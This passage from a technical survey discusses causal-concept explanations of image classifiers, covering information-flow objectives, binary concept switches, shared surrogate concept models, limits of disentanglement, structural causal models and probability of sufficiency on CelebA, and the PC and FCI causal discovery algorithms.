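O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose information flow because a difference between two averages can miss an effect. Suppose a classifier answers "8" for strokes of medium thickness and "3" for very thin and very thick ones. Comparing the two extremes would show no effect of thickness, but the information flow is positive. Information flow can also miss effects, because it averages over β before comparing. If a causal variable raises the output for some values of β and lowers it equally for others, its information flow can be zero. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a variant that holds β fixed, which would detect such an effect.

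Their method draws α and β independently, so nothing confounds α, and p(Y | do(α)) equals p(Y | α). Information flow and mutual information are then the same number, which the method estimates by sampling. For the digits described below, each training step draws 100 values of α, combines each with 25 values of β, decodes the results and averages the classifier's probabilities. The full objective is

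```
maximise   I(α; Y) + λ * (similarity between generated and real images)
```

Training needs the gradient of each class probability with respect to the image, so query-only access is not enough.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show the effect of the weight λ with a toy example in two dimensions. The data form a round cloud of points, and the classifier outputs "yes" only in the upper right quarter. A causal variable has the most influence if it moves points diagonally, towards the middle of the "yes" region. With a small λ, both causal variables therefore end up pointing that way, instead of one moving points right and the other moving them up, as we might hope. A larger λ gives more weight to reproducing the data, which pushes the variables apart because two nearly identical directions can't reproduce a round cloud.

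To choose the number of variables, non-causal ones are added until the images stop improving, and then converted to causal ones, one at a time, until their influence on the prediction stops rising. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this gave one causal variable and seven non-causal ones. Changing the causal variable altered the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 but not the slant or thickness, while changing the others altered slant or thickness but not the classification. Heat maps can't separate these properties, just as they can't separate the shape of a bird's wing from its pattern.

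They also explained a network that distinguishes T-shirts, dresses and coats, using two causal and four non-causal variables. Randomizing a causal variable significantly lowered the network's accuracy, while randomizing a non-causal one had a negligible effect. This confirms that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the variables are good concepts, because the training rewarded this difference.

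For the clothes, the causal variables carried 1.03 nats of information about the output, and the maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10. At most 0.07 nats (about 0.1 bits) of uncertainty remain. The error rate of the best guess is at most half the uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only the causal variables could predict the network's answer with at most 5% errors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest using this bound to check that the generator is large enough. But the bound applies only to images that the generator produces, so it doesn't cover an unusual coat that the generator would never produce.

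### Switches for the parts of a letter

With more classes, a causal variable can be hard to name. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-Box Model Explanation* (Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) applied the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to a classifier for the handwritten letters A to F, using ten variables, three of them causal. Decreasing the most influential variable turned one D into a B and another into a C. Increasing it changed the middle stroke of some letters, but also the shape of the right stroke in A and B.

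Tran and colleagues want explanations of the form "this is class Y because it has A and B and does not have C", so they build parts that are present or absent into the generator. It has three kinds of hidden variable:

- a switch s_i, which is 1 if concept i is present and 0 if it is absent
- a variant v_i, which describes what the concept looks like when present, such as the length of a stroke
- global variants b, such as the slant or width of the whole letter

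```
image = decoder( s_1*v_1, ..., s_M*v_M, b )
```

When a switch is off, the decoder receives 0 for that concept, whatever its variant. Each v_i is at least 0.5, which keeps a concept that is on distinct from one that is off. Only the switches are supposed to affect the classification. The loss has three parts:

```
loss = L_VAE + λ_R * L_R + λ_CE * L_CE          L_CE = -I(s; Y)
```

L_VAE is the ordinary VAE loss, and L_CE rewards switches that together have a large influence on the output. L_R makes the concepts easier to interpret. When Tran and colleagues trained without L_R on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, they got a switch that replaced every 4, 7 and 9 with a 1. This switch has a very large effect but doesn't explain what makes a digit a 1. L_R therefore penalises switches that change many pixels and switches that both add and remove pixels. With these penalties, the training found a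 switch for the top stroke, which distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The first penalty suits many kinds of images, but the second is specific to gray-scale images.

For the six letters, they used three switches, which turned out to control the bottom, middle and right strokes. In idealised form, the letters differ as follows:

| Letter | Bottom stroke | Middle stroke | Right stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes |
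| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | no | yes |
| E | yes | yes | no |
| F | no | yes | no |

To explain why the classifier labelled an image "E", the method encodes the image, flips one switch at a time, decodes the result and runs the classifier on the new image. Removing the bottom stroke changes the label to F, removing the middle stroke changes it to C, and adding a right stroke changes it to B. Changing the length of the middle stroke leaves the label as E. The explanation is therefore that the classifier labelled the image "E" because it has a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and no right stroke.

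E is a convenient example because every flip leads to another letter. Removing the bottom stroke from a C, however, leaves none of the three strokes, a combination that no letter in the table has. The classifier must still choose one of its six letters, and its answer reflects how it behaves on a shape unlike anything in its training data.

### Letting the switches occur together

The switches of an ordinary VAE would be independent, but strokes aren't. Each letter has its own combination, so some strokes appear together more often than chance would produce. Tran and colleagues argue that useful concepts often depend on the class and hence on each other. They estimate how often each combination occurs from the images themselves, where q(s_i | x) is the encoder's probability for switch i on image x:

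```
p*(s) = average over images x of  q(s_1 | x) * ... * q(s_M | x)
```

Each product treats the switches as independent for a single image, but the average of the products doesn't. If an encoder recognised gray hair and wrinkles perfectly, the average would assign 37% to portraits with both, as in the collection, whereas independent switches would assign 25%. This difference affects the measured influence, because gray hair and wrinkles together carry 0.424 bits about the output when they occur together as often as in the collection, but only 0.325 bits if they are independent.

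Tran and colleagues prove that the information flow from all the switches together still equals their mutual information with the output, provided the other hidden variables are independent of the switches. In the portrait example, setting both hair and wrinkles leaves no third feature for either to stand in for. The equality doesn't extend to a single switch, because its association with the output includes the influence of any other switch that tends to occur with it.

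To measure the effects of individual switches, they therefore use interventions. For each switch, they calculate the share of images in class u that move to class v when the switch is set to 1, and the same when it is set to 0. The total transition effect (TTE) adds up these shares:

```
TTE = (1/M) * sum over switches i and pairs of classes u ≠ v of
      [ share moving from u to v under do(s_i=1)
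      + share moving from u to v under do(s_i=0) ]
```

(The published formula sums over all pairs of classes. That would give every set of concepts the same total, so it presumably leaves out images whose class doesn't change.)

The model was trained on the four digits ten times with the estimated distribution p*, ten times with an independent prior and ten times without the influence term. With the independent prior, some runs had high mutual information but a low TTE. The two measures agreed better with p*. Without the influence term, training found no causal concepts. The independent prior probably failed in some runs because it gives weight to combinations of concepts that rarely or never occur. A generator can then get a high influence score from pictures that look like no real digit, even though changing a concept in a real digit has little effect on the prediction.

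This supports estimating the distribution, although the test covers only four digits. More runs wouldn't reveal whether a switch changes something other than what its name suggests, because mutual information and TTE are both computed by running the classifier on the generator's images.

Tran and colleagues note that binary concepts are poorly suited to properties such as colour or length, and that finding interpretable concepts may be harder in more complex domains. They leave medical images, text and tables to future work.

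### Sharing concepts among several classifiers

An organisation may run several classifiers on the same images, and explaining each with its own set of concepts would make them hard to compare. *SurroCBM* uses one set for all of them. Its encoder and decoder work as in a VAE, and a table of zeros and ones, called the explanation mask, records which concepts each classifier needs. For each classifier, a soft decision tree then predicts the output from the selected concepts. A soft tree makes graded decisions at its branches, so the whole system can learn together:

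```
loss = L_VAE + λ1 * (disagreement with the classifiers' outputs)
             + λ2 * (dependence among concepts + λ3 * size of the mask

+ λ4 * complexity of the trees)
```

The measure of disagreement needs only the classifiers' outputs. The measure of dependence is total correlation, which is zero when the concepts are statistically independent. After the first round of training, the decoder generates additional images from newly drawn concept values, and training continues on these images.

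One experiment used pictures of three-digit numbers made up of 0s, 1s and 5s, with four classifiers and six concepts to find. For the classifier that checks whether the last two digits match, the mask selected two concepts, one that changed the second digit and one that changed the third. The table shows how large the trees were and how accurately they reproduced each task, first without and then with the generated images.

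| What the classifier predicts | Concepts used | Tree nodes | Accuracy | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Whether the last two digits match | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The surrogate does well when one or two concepts decide the answer. For the sum, it needs 27 nodes, which few people could follow, and is still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Even the eight-node tree oddly has two separate regions for a matching pair of 5s, which *SurroCBM* attributes to how the tree's training started.

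The trained concepts can also explain a new classifier. This requires learning only a new column of the mask and a new tree, while everything else stays fixed. Accuracy was 92% for a new task that needed one concept and 67% for one that needed three, so reused concepts, like the original explanations, seem to work less well when a task needs several concepts.

*SurroCBM* reports more "information flow" from concepts to tasks than in a VAE trained without the classifiers. However, it calculates mutual information, which equals information flow only if nothing confounds the concepts. Training a surrogate to match a classifier's outputs doesn't remove confounding.

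### When the generator fits but the concept is wrong

To give the causal effect of gray hair, a method of this kind needs a variable that changes gray hair and nothing else. A generator can reproduce the data without having such a variable. Several generators with independent hidden variables reproduce every frequency in the portrait collection exactly. The table lists three of them, with the influence of the variable that each draws first.

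| How the generator works | Effect on mean score | Information flow |
|---|---|---|
| Draws age, then hair and wrinkles to match | 0.52 | 0.205 bits |
| Draws gray hair, then wrinkles to match | 0.696 | 0.385 bits |
| Draws wrinkles, then hair to match | 0.488 | 0.179 bits |

Suppose we allow one causal variable with two values and call the rest non-causal. All three generators fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on the influence term, which is highest for the second. Changing its causal variable turns the hair gray, so we would name the variable "gray hair". But the change also makes wrinkles more common, as it would in a generator trained only on the gray-hair label, so the variable's effect is 0.696 rather than 0.60. The objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues favours this generator precisely because its variable also changes wrinkles. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation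 depends on their modelling decisions, as it does here.

The independence of the variables is part of the problem. If one variable fully determined hair colour and affected nothing else, and all the other variables were independent of it, gray hair and wrinkles would not be associated in the generated portraits. Switches that can occur together avoid this conflict. One for hair and one for wrinkles, with effects of 0.60 and 0.20, could reproduce the collection. This supports the approach of Tran and colleagues more strongly than their digit experiment does, but it doesn't show that training will find these two switches.

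The difficulty is general. A representation is called disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one underlying factor in the data, such as the colour or position of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can guarantee such a representation from the data alone, without assumptions about the model and the data. Their theorem concerns a generator with two or more independent hidden variables, z. There are infinitely many ways to transform z into new variables f(z) such that

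```
f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
every component of f(z) depends on every component of z
```

In the simplest case, a generator draws images from two independent standard normal variables, z1 for colour and z2 for size. The variables a = (z1 + z2)/√2 and b = (z1 - z2)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, but changing a alone changes both colour and size. A second generator could take a and b as inputs, convert them back to z1 and z2, and then draw the image as the first one does. Both generators produce the same collection of images, so no amount of data can show which one has the right variables.

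A well-chosen method could still succeed in practice, because real data may have structure it can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random starts for each setting, training more than 12,000 models in all. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

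Two of the six methods penalise total correlation, as *SurroCBM* does. For most of the methods, stronger penalties made the hidden variables less correlated when the encoder's output was sampled, but generally made the encoder's average values more correlated. People normally use those averages as the representation, so the penalty doesn't ensure that the concept values a person sees are independent.

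### What the classifier's outputs add

The theorem doesn't apply directly to methods that also learn from a classifier, because the classifier's outputs act as a kind of label. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe their method as disentanglement supervised by the classifier's probabilities. For a classifier with a single straight boundary and data in a round cloud, they prove that the best causal variable is perpendicular to the boundary, whereas the data alone would allow any direction.

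The classifier's outputs help less in separating several causal variables from each other. Mutual information depends on the variables jointly, so mixing them reversibly doesn't change it. Applying the transformation of Locatello and colleagues to the causal variables alone would therefore leave both the influence and the generated images unchanged. The method can separate slant, which the classifier ignores, from the strokes that affect the prediction, but its objective doesn't favor one variable per stroke. Separating the strokes requires other assumptions, such as those built into the network's architecture.

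Tran and colleagues supply some of these assumptions explicitly. Suppose we keep the switch for the bottom stroke but replace the switch for the middle stroke with one that is on when exactly one of the two strokes is present. The new pair carries the same information, and a flexible enough decoder could draw the same letters from it. Flipping the first switch on an F would then add a bottom stroke and remove the middle one, producing a C. The influence term can't exclude this pair, but the penalty for adding and removing pixels at the same time disfavours it. The clean explanation of E therefore depends heavily on a rule that suits pen strokes. A similar rule would be harder to find for portraits, where turning hair gray replaces one colour with another.

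A user can look for mixed concepts by checking what else changes in the generated pictures, and can repeat the training to see whether the same concepts return. Neither check is conclusive. The second generator in the portrait table changes only the frequency of wrinkles, so a few examples might not reveal the mixing. The training could also arrive at that generator every time because it has the highest influence. Changing the hair in real portraits while keeping the skin the same would be a better test, since it doesn't rely on the same generator.

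### A graph without arrows between concepts

These methods learn the hidden variables but fix the form of the graph in advance. Each variable has an arrow to the image, the image has an arrow to the output, and there are no arrows between variables. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest allowing dependent variables in future work. They expect measuring the influence to be fairly easy and learning variables with a causal structure to be harder. Tran and colleagues estimate how often switches occur together, but say they don't aim to learn the dependence between concepts. They rule out two generators with causal structure, CausalVAE and CausalGAN, because these need extra knowledge, such as concept labels or a causal graph.

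Without causal arrows between variables, changing one variable leaves all the others as they were. This is enough to test whether the classifier would still recognize an E without its middle stroke, but not how the score would change if a person were older, unless the generator has a single age variable that changes both hair and skin at the right rates. If hair and wrinkles have separate variables, the answer requires arrows from age to both, and neither the variables nor their estimated frequencies determine those arrows.

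## Drawing the causal graph from domain knowledge

Someone who knows the subject can often supply the arrows that the data can't determine. For example, we know without a statistical test that age turns hair gray and that gray hair doesn't make people older. The expert has to choose the concepts and draw the arrows between them. The resulting graph and data on how often the concepts occur together are enough to calculate the average effect of an intervention. A question about one person also requires an equation for each concept. Without the equations, the old, gray-haired, wrinkled person in the portrait example could have an expected score of either 0.272 or 0.24 if they had been young.

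### A known graph with learned probabilities

*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) assumes a known causal graph and concept labels for every training image. For each concept, the method trains a small neural network that takes the values of the concept's direct causes and returns the probability of each value the concept can have. In the portrait example, the network for gray hair would take a person's age and return 0.8 or 0.2.

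To explain a prediction, the method sets one concept to a new value, draws new values for everything downstream of it and leaves the other concepts unchanged. An image generator then uses these values to produce a picture that otherwise resembles the original, and the classifier runs on it. The average output over many draws is the effect of the intervention for that image.

Drawing new noise values discards some information about the person. In the portrait example it gives 0.24, the figure for any young person, because it ignores that this person went gray in old age. Parafita and Vitrià draw new values deliberately, because their networks learn probabilities and use the noise only to sample from them. If a concept has three possible values, low noise numbers could stand for the first value or for a scattered mixture of all three. This choice is arbitrary, but the counterfactual would depend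 on it if the original noise were kept.

They found no generator that was good enough. An intervention can produce combinations that are rare in the data, such as a woman with a moustache, and the image-editing models of the time learned to avoid unrealistic pictures. The quality of their edits also fell as more attributes changed at once, which happens whenever a concept has several effects.

Parafita and Vitrià used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 synthetic images covering every combination of six factors, so they could look up images instead of generating them. They invented a causal graph and sampled images to match it. A coin toss decided each image's type, which the classifier had to infer, and the type influenced the floor hue. Brightness was roughly the average of floor hue and wall hue, and they kept only images of medium brightness, so a high floor hue tended to go with a low wall hue.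 As a result, wall hue was associated with the type, although neither affected the other.

They then examined one image that the classifier got wrong, trying every value of each factor with 100 samples per value. The image's floor hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and the only change that corrected the mistake was moving it to between 0.6 and 0.9. They concluded that the floor hue caused the error. That seems right for changes to one factor at a time, since the pictures were exact, but the conclusion rests on one image and they had written the graph themselves.

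*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used a generator called *ImageCFGen* to produce counterfactual portraits from a graph of CelebA attributes. Bjøru and colleagues object that such methods estimate the equations from observations under general assumptions, such as linearity. They would rather have an expert design the equations.

### From noise to prediction in three components

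The framework of Bjøru and colleagues is a world graph with three components:

```
causal model M:  noise u                          → concepts z
generator α:     concepts z, residual factors w   → image x
classifier h:    image x                          → prediction
```

The residual factors w are whatever else determines the image, such as the background. They need not be interpretable, but they must be independent of the concepts. The noise terms must also be independent of each other, which rules out unlisted common causes of two concepts. The classifier can be any black box, however inaccurate. Explaining its prediction for one image takes four steps:

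1. Find the image's concept values z and residual factors w.
2. Set the chosen concept to a new value, and use M to calculate the probability of each combination of values for the concepts downstream, given the values in the original image.
3. Use α to draw a picture for each combination, with w unchanged.
4. Run h on the pictures and add up the probabilities of the combinations that change the prediction.

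This differs from Parafita and Vitrià's method in the second step, where M uses the original values to narrow down the noise instead of drawing new noise.

### The probability of sufficiency

The sum in the last step is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that changing a concept would have been enough to flip the prediction. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) uses it to explain loan decisions. In one example, an applicant called Maeve is turned down, but would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. The paper also uses the probability of necessity, which applies to people who got the good outcome. Another applicant, Irrfan, got his loan, but would have had a 53% chance of being turned down if his credit history had been worse. The data are tables whose columns are already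 concepts, so the method doesn't need a generator.

For a concept C with value c and a classifier that predicts y, Bjøru and colleagues write the probability of sufficiency as

```
PS = P( prediction would be y' under do(C=c') | C = c, prediction = y, context )
```

where c' and y' differ from c and y. In the local form, the context is a single image, including its other concepts and its residual factors. In the subgroup form, the context is a set of shared attributes, such as "male and wearing glasses", and the estimate is the average of the local values over the images that fit. In the most general global form there is no context or original prediction at all, and the formula reduces to P(prediction = y' | do(C=c')). This last quantity is an average over everyone, including people who already had the new prediction.

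The probability of sufficiency covers only people whose prediction could change and counts flips in one direction, so it differs from an average causal effect. If a concept flips the prediction from "young" to "old" for some people and from "old" to "young" for equally many others, its average effect is zero but its probability of sufficiency is positive.

### What each causal model can answer

Suppose the portrait classifier outputs "old" when its score exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the hair is gray. If a young person with neither gray hair nor wrinkles had been old, how likely would the classifier have been to output "old"?

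Under the equations for the portraits, having no gray hair in youth means that U_G is at least 0.2, and having gray hair in old age requires U_G below 0.8. The probability of gray hair in old age, given none in youth, is therefore 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This model is a fully specified SCM because it includes both the equations and the noise distribution.

If we know the graph and the frequencies but not the equations, the model is a partially specified SCM, and we can only say that the answer is between 0.75 and 1. It is 1 if everyone who isn't gray when young turns gray when old.

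A causal Bayesian network has the arrows and the probability of each concept given its direct causes, but no equations. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) explains that without the equations, the network can only answer interventional questions. For example, it can tell us that making a randomly chosen person old would produce the answer "old" with probability 0.80, but it can't answer our question about this particular person.

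Bjøru and colleagues make the same comparison for a woman in CelebA whom their classifier correctly judged young. They ask how likely the classifier would have been to call her old if she had been old.

| Causal model | Portrait example | Woman in CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified SCM | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| Partially specified SCM | 0.75 to 1 | 0.121 to 0.138 |
| Causal Bayesian network (average question) | 0.80 | 0.137 |
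| No arrows between concepts | 0 | 0 |

To get an exact answer, they had to design equations. Their equation for gray hair has two causes, gender and age. These have four combinations, and a rule must specify gray or not gray for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The noise term determines which rule applies to a person. A partially specified SCM can allow all 16, but Bjøru and colleagues kept five:

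| When the person has gray hair | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never | 77.4% |
| Only if male and old | 15.1% |
| Only if old | 7.1% |
| If male at any age, or if female and old | 0.3% |
| Always | 0.1% |

With these five rules, the frequencies of gray hair in the four groups determine all the shares. The excluded rules include those that make someone gray when young but not when old, which are biologically implausible.

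Excluding them also explains why the exact answer is the lower end of the interval in the portrait example, and probably for the CelebA woman too. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that estimates made under monotonicity, the assumption that a change never works in the opposite direction, are lower bounds when the assumption is dropped. An expert who makes this natural assumption therefore chooses the lowest probability of sufficiency that fits the data.

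The intervals can be much wider. In the portrait example, 20% of young people and 80% of old people have gray hair. For a young person with gray hair, any probability from 0 to 1 that the hair would also be gray if the person were old fits the data. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two fully specified models can fit the same data and give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. The danger is greatest for unusual cases, which often most need explaining.

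Partial knowledge helps even if an expert can exclude only a few rules and the model still allows more than one answer. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) likewise tightens the bounds by restricting which counterfactual distributions are possible. Galhotra and colleagues derive bounds from the graph and past decisions. They derive exact values if the decision is monotone in the attribute and the observed variables account for the confounding.

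Computing the interval can be hard, though. A yes-or-no concept with three yes-or-no causes has 256 possible rules, and one with four has 65,536. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) proves that inference in partially specified models is NP-hard even for a polytree, a graph with no loops of any kind, so a fast exact method that works in all cases probably doesn't exist.

### Explaining who looks young and who looks attractive

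In their demonstration, Bjøru and colleagues used two classifiers trained on CelebA, one for "young" and one for "attractive". Both were 50-layer ResNets, a standard type of image network, with accuracies above 80%. The researchers chose as concepts the annotated attributes that correlated most with each target, and they used StarGAN to edit the portraits.

For people whom the first classifier judged young, they calculated how often a single change would have made it answer "old":

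| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Add gray hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

Gray hair was sufficient for 58% of the men but only 18% of the women. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the importance of hair color could prompt a search for bias. The gap between men and women might also come from the generator, StarGAN. By their equation, about 23% of old men in the collection have gray hair, compared with 7.5% of old women, so StarGAN had fewer gray-haired women to learn from. They acknowledge that the gray-haired pictures were of poorer quality and that this may have affected a result.

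When StarGAN made the woman with the probability of 0.121 old, the classifier called her old only if she also had gray hair or glasses. Her result therefore depends on how often old women have gray hair or glasses, and the model's frequencies come from photographs of celebrities. If half of old women had gray hair, the probability would be about 0.5 or more, even with the same classifier and arrows. Readers who don't know which population the 12% describes will probably misunderstand it. Bjøru and colleagues mention that an expert could adjust the frequencies to match the general population.

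The figures below compare the probability of sufficiency with TCAV scores for the attractiveness classifier. They are for young women whom the classifier judged unattractive, except that the TCAV scores include women of all ages.

| Change | Probability of sufficiency | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.995 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.745 |
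| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.660 |

They suggest that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows may have inflated the TCAV score. But 0.995 and 0.034 can both be right, since a change could raise almost all of the classifier's scores slightly and push few of them over the threshold. The result for removing arched eyebrows is harder to reconcile with TCAV, which indicates that removal lowers nearly all of the classifier's scores. Removal changed the classifier's output to "attractive" for 8.5% of the women and 21.4% of young men. Correlated concepts or unintended changes by the generator could explain this.

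### Where the arrows came from

To build the graph in this demonstration, Bjøru and colleagues used a procedure that looks for pairs of concepts that remain associated in the data and asks an expert which way the arrow should point. A large language model served as the expert, although they write that the model's designer could also play this role. They also imposed some constraints themselves. They required age and gender to be independent, although the two are associated in CelebA, because the association seemed to be an accident of which celebrities were in the collection. They also required smiling and having a big nose to be conditionally independent.

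Language models are a reasonable choice for choosing the directions of edges. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) cites research in which they do quite well at deciding which of two variables is the cause, but can struggle to tell causation from correlation, which it notes people also confuse. In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor found in simulations that consulting an expert beats purely data-driven learning once the expert gets at least two thirds of the directions right.

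An arrow is wrong in either direction if neither concept affects the other. The graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, but Bjøru and colleagues concede that gender probably doesn't affect smiling directly. The arrow is a fair summary of a longer chain of causes if social expectations lead women to smile more, but it is wrong if the association comes from how the photographs were selected. The published results probably don't depend on this arrow, because none of them comes from changing anyone's gender.

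The arrow from makeup to a pointy nose is part of the reason adding makeup has a probability of sufficiency of 0.410 instead of 0.353. The interval for all equations compatible with the graph and the data is 0.401 to 0.442, so 0.353 is too low whichever equations are correct. But the interval relies on the arrows being right. Although makeup can make a nose look narrower, the association might instead arise because professional photographers who photograph women in makeup also choose flattering angles. Makeup itself would then not change how the nose looks, and the interval might exclude the correct value.

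Assuming that attributes don't affect each other can also make their scores misleading. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri et al., 2022) also explains an attractiveness classifier trained on CelebA. It assumes that six attributes, including youth, maleness and heavy makeup, are independent. But its image editor often changed other attributes along with the intended one, which the paper describes as a sign that the editor respects possible confounding. A high score for makeup could then be partly due to a change in apparent age, even though the graph has no arrow from makeup to youth. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't separate the effects of the attributes, and proposes learning a structural causal model to do so.

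### What the vocabulary leaves out

Even a perfect graph over the chosen concepts isn't enough. The image's other properties are included in the residual factors w, which the framework holds fixed when a concept changes. This is correct only if changing the concept wouldn't have affected anything in w.

Suppose the expert includes age and gray hair in the portrait example but forgets wrinkles. Age causes wrinkles, so w now depends on one of the concepts. For the old, gray-haired, wrinkled person, the framework makes the person young, changes the hair with the right probability and leaves the wrinkles in place. The expected score is then 0.1 + 0.6/4 + 0.2 = 0.45, instead of 0.272. An auditor would underestimate how strongly the classifier responds to age.

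The opposite error is also possible, because a generator may change an unlisted property along with a listed one, as when the generator asked for gray hair also added wrinkles. If people in makeup mostly pose under soft studio lighting and the vocabulary omits lighting, the explanation may attribute the lighting's effect to makeup. Bjøru and colleagues describe this danger in general terms. It is greater when the classifier, the generator and the graph all come from the same dataset, as theirs did, because all three can reflect the same accidental association.

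Their implementation doesn't satisfy the independence assumption. They had no way to separate w from the concepts, so they used the entire original image as w, which still shows the person's original age and hair. They rely on StarGAN to replace every trace of the old concept values, and they checked this only by looking at samples.

The labels are also yes-or-no, so "young" covers a wide range of ages, and StarGAN may make someone who is nearly old look younger even when the age label stays the same. If it also adds glasses and the prediction changes, the explanation will attribute the change to the glasses. Running the classifier on an image that StarGAN has redrawn with all the concepts unchanged would reveal some of these errors, since any change in the prediction would be due to the redrawing.

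The obvious remedy for missing concepts is to add them to the vocabulary. Once z includes wrinkles or lighting, an expert can draw the arrows that connect them to the other concepts, or decide that there are none. But a larger vocabulary makes the causal model harder to specify. Each additional yes-or-no cause squares the number of rules that a concept's equation could follow, and someone has to decide which of them make sense.

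## Learning the causal graph from data

An expert can draw the arrows between a handful of concepts, but the bird photographs from earlier sections have 312 annotated attributes, or 48,516 pairs to judge. Causal discovery algorithms instead infer the arrows from data. The main approach tests which concepts are statistically independent, either across all inputs or among inputs that agree on certain other concepts. It needs only a table of each input's concepts and the classifier's answer.

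### From independence to arrows

Like gray hair and wrinkles, two concepts can be associated only through a third. What happens when we hold the third concept constant depends on the arrows:

```
chain      A → B → C    A and C are associated, but independent given B
fork       A ← B → C    A and C are associated, but independent given B
collider   A → B ← C    A and C are independent, but associated given B
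```

"Given B" means among cases with the same value of B. A collider behaves differently. For example, if gray hair and hats are unrelated but either can make a classifier label a portrait "old", then among the portraits labeled old, those without gray hair are more likely to show a hat.

*Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) describes the PC algorithm, which exploits this difference. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables, then deletes the edge between two variables if it finds a set of other variables that makes them independent, and records that set. Next, it looks for three variables A – B – C with no edge between A and C. If B is not in the set that separated A from C, B must be a collider, so both edges point to it. Finally, the algorithm directs any remaining edges that must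 point a particular way to avoid a cycle or another collider.

In the portrait example, let the score be the probability that the classifier answers "old", and add the answer to the table. Gray hair and wrinkles are independent given age, so the edge between them goes. Age and the answer are independent given gray hair and wrinkles, so that edge goes too. The answer isn't in the set that separated gray hair from wrinkles, which makes it a collider:

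```
gray hair → answer ← wrinkles
gray hair – age – wrinkles
```

The algorithm has correctly found that the classifier responds to gray hair and wrinkles, and to age only through them. It can't determine the direction of the edges connecting age to gray hair and wrinkles, because a fork at age and a chain through age in either direction are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences.

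The PC algorithm makes two strong assumptions. One is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. The other is that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. Colombo and colleagues show what goes wrong when the second assumption fails. Suppose one hidden cause affects X1 and X2, and another affects X2 and X3. Then X1 and X3 are independent, and both are associated with X2. The PC algorithm outputs a graph in which X1 and X3 cause X2, although changing either would have no effect on it. This error is especially likely with concept vocabularies, since they rarely include everything the classifier responds to.

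### How FCI allows for hidden causes

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) allows for hidden causes. It puts a mark at each end of every edge. An arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B means that B does not cause A. A tail at A means that A causes B, possibly through other variables. A circle means that the data leave both possibilities open. The resulting partial ancestral graph (PAG) shows what all the graphs compatible with the independences have in common, however many hidden variables they contain.

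The prediction comes last, so an edge between a concept and the prediction always has an arrowhead at the prediction. That leaves four cases:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| concept ↔ prediction | The concept is not a cause, but the two share a hidden cause |
| concept o→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or the two share a hidden cause, or both |
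| no edge | The two are independent given some set of measured concepts |

FCI works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables, with a circle at both ends of each edge.
2. Delete edges as the PC algorithm does. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) notes that FCI tries small sets first, so it begins by testing each pair with nothing held constant.
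3. Mark the colliders provisionally.
4. Use these marks to find further sets worth testing, and delete more edges. This step is necessary because, with hidden causes, separating two variables can require holding constant a variable that isn't connected to either of them.
5. Erase all the marks and identify the colliders again.
6. Apply a list of orientation rules until none of them changes anything.

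One rule in the last step applies when the edge between A and B has an arrowhead at B, the edge between B and C has a circle at B, and A and C are not connected. Step 5 would have found B if it were a collider, so the circle must be a tail, and the edge becomes B → C. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), the original rules found every arrowhead that the independences determine but missed some tails, which later rules supplied. With perfect information about the independences, a circle remains only where at least one compatible graph has an arrowhead and at least one has a tail.

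On the portraits, FCI finds the same four edges as the PC algorithm, and it can also prove that gray hair is a cause of the answer. Suppose that only a hidden cause linked the two, so that their edge had an arrowhead at gray hair. Gray hair is not a collider between age and the answer, so it would have to cause age. By the same reasoning, age would have to cause wrinkles, and wrinkles would have to cause the answer. Gray hair would then still cause the answer, through age and wrinkles. So gray hair is a cause of the answer in every compatible graph, and the edge is gray hair → answer. The arrow doesn't give the size of the effect or show that it is direct, since in some of these graphs gray hair affects the answer only through age and wrinkles.

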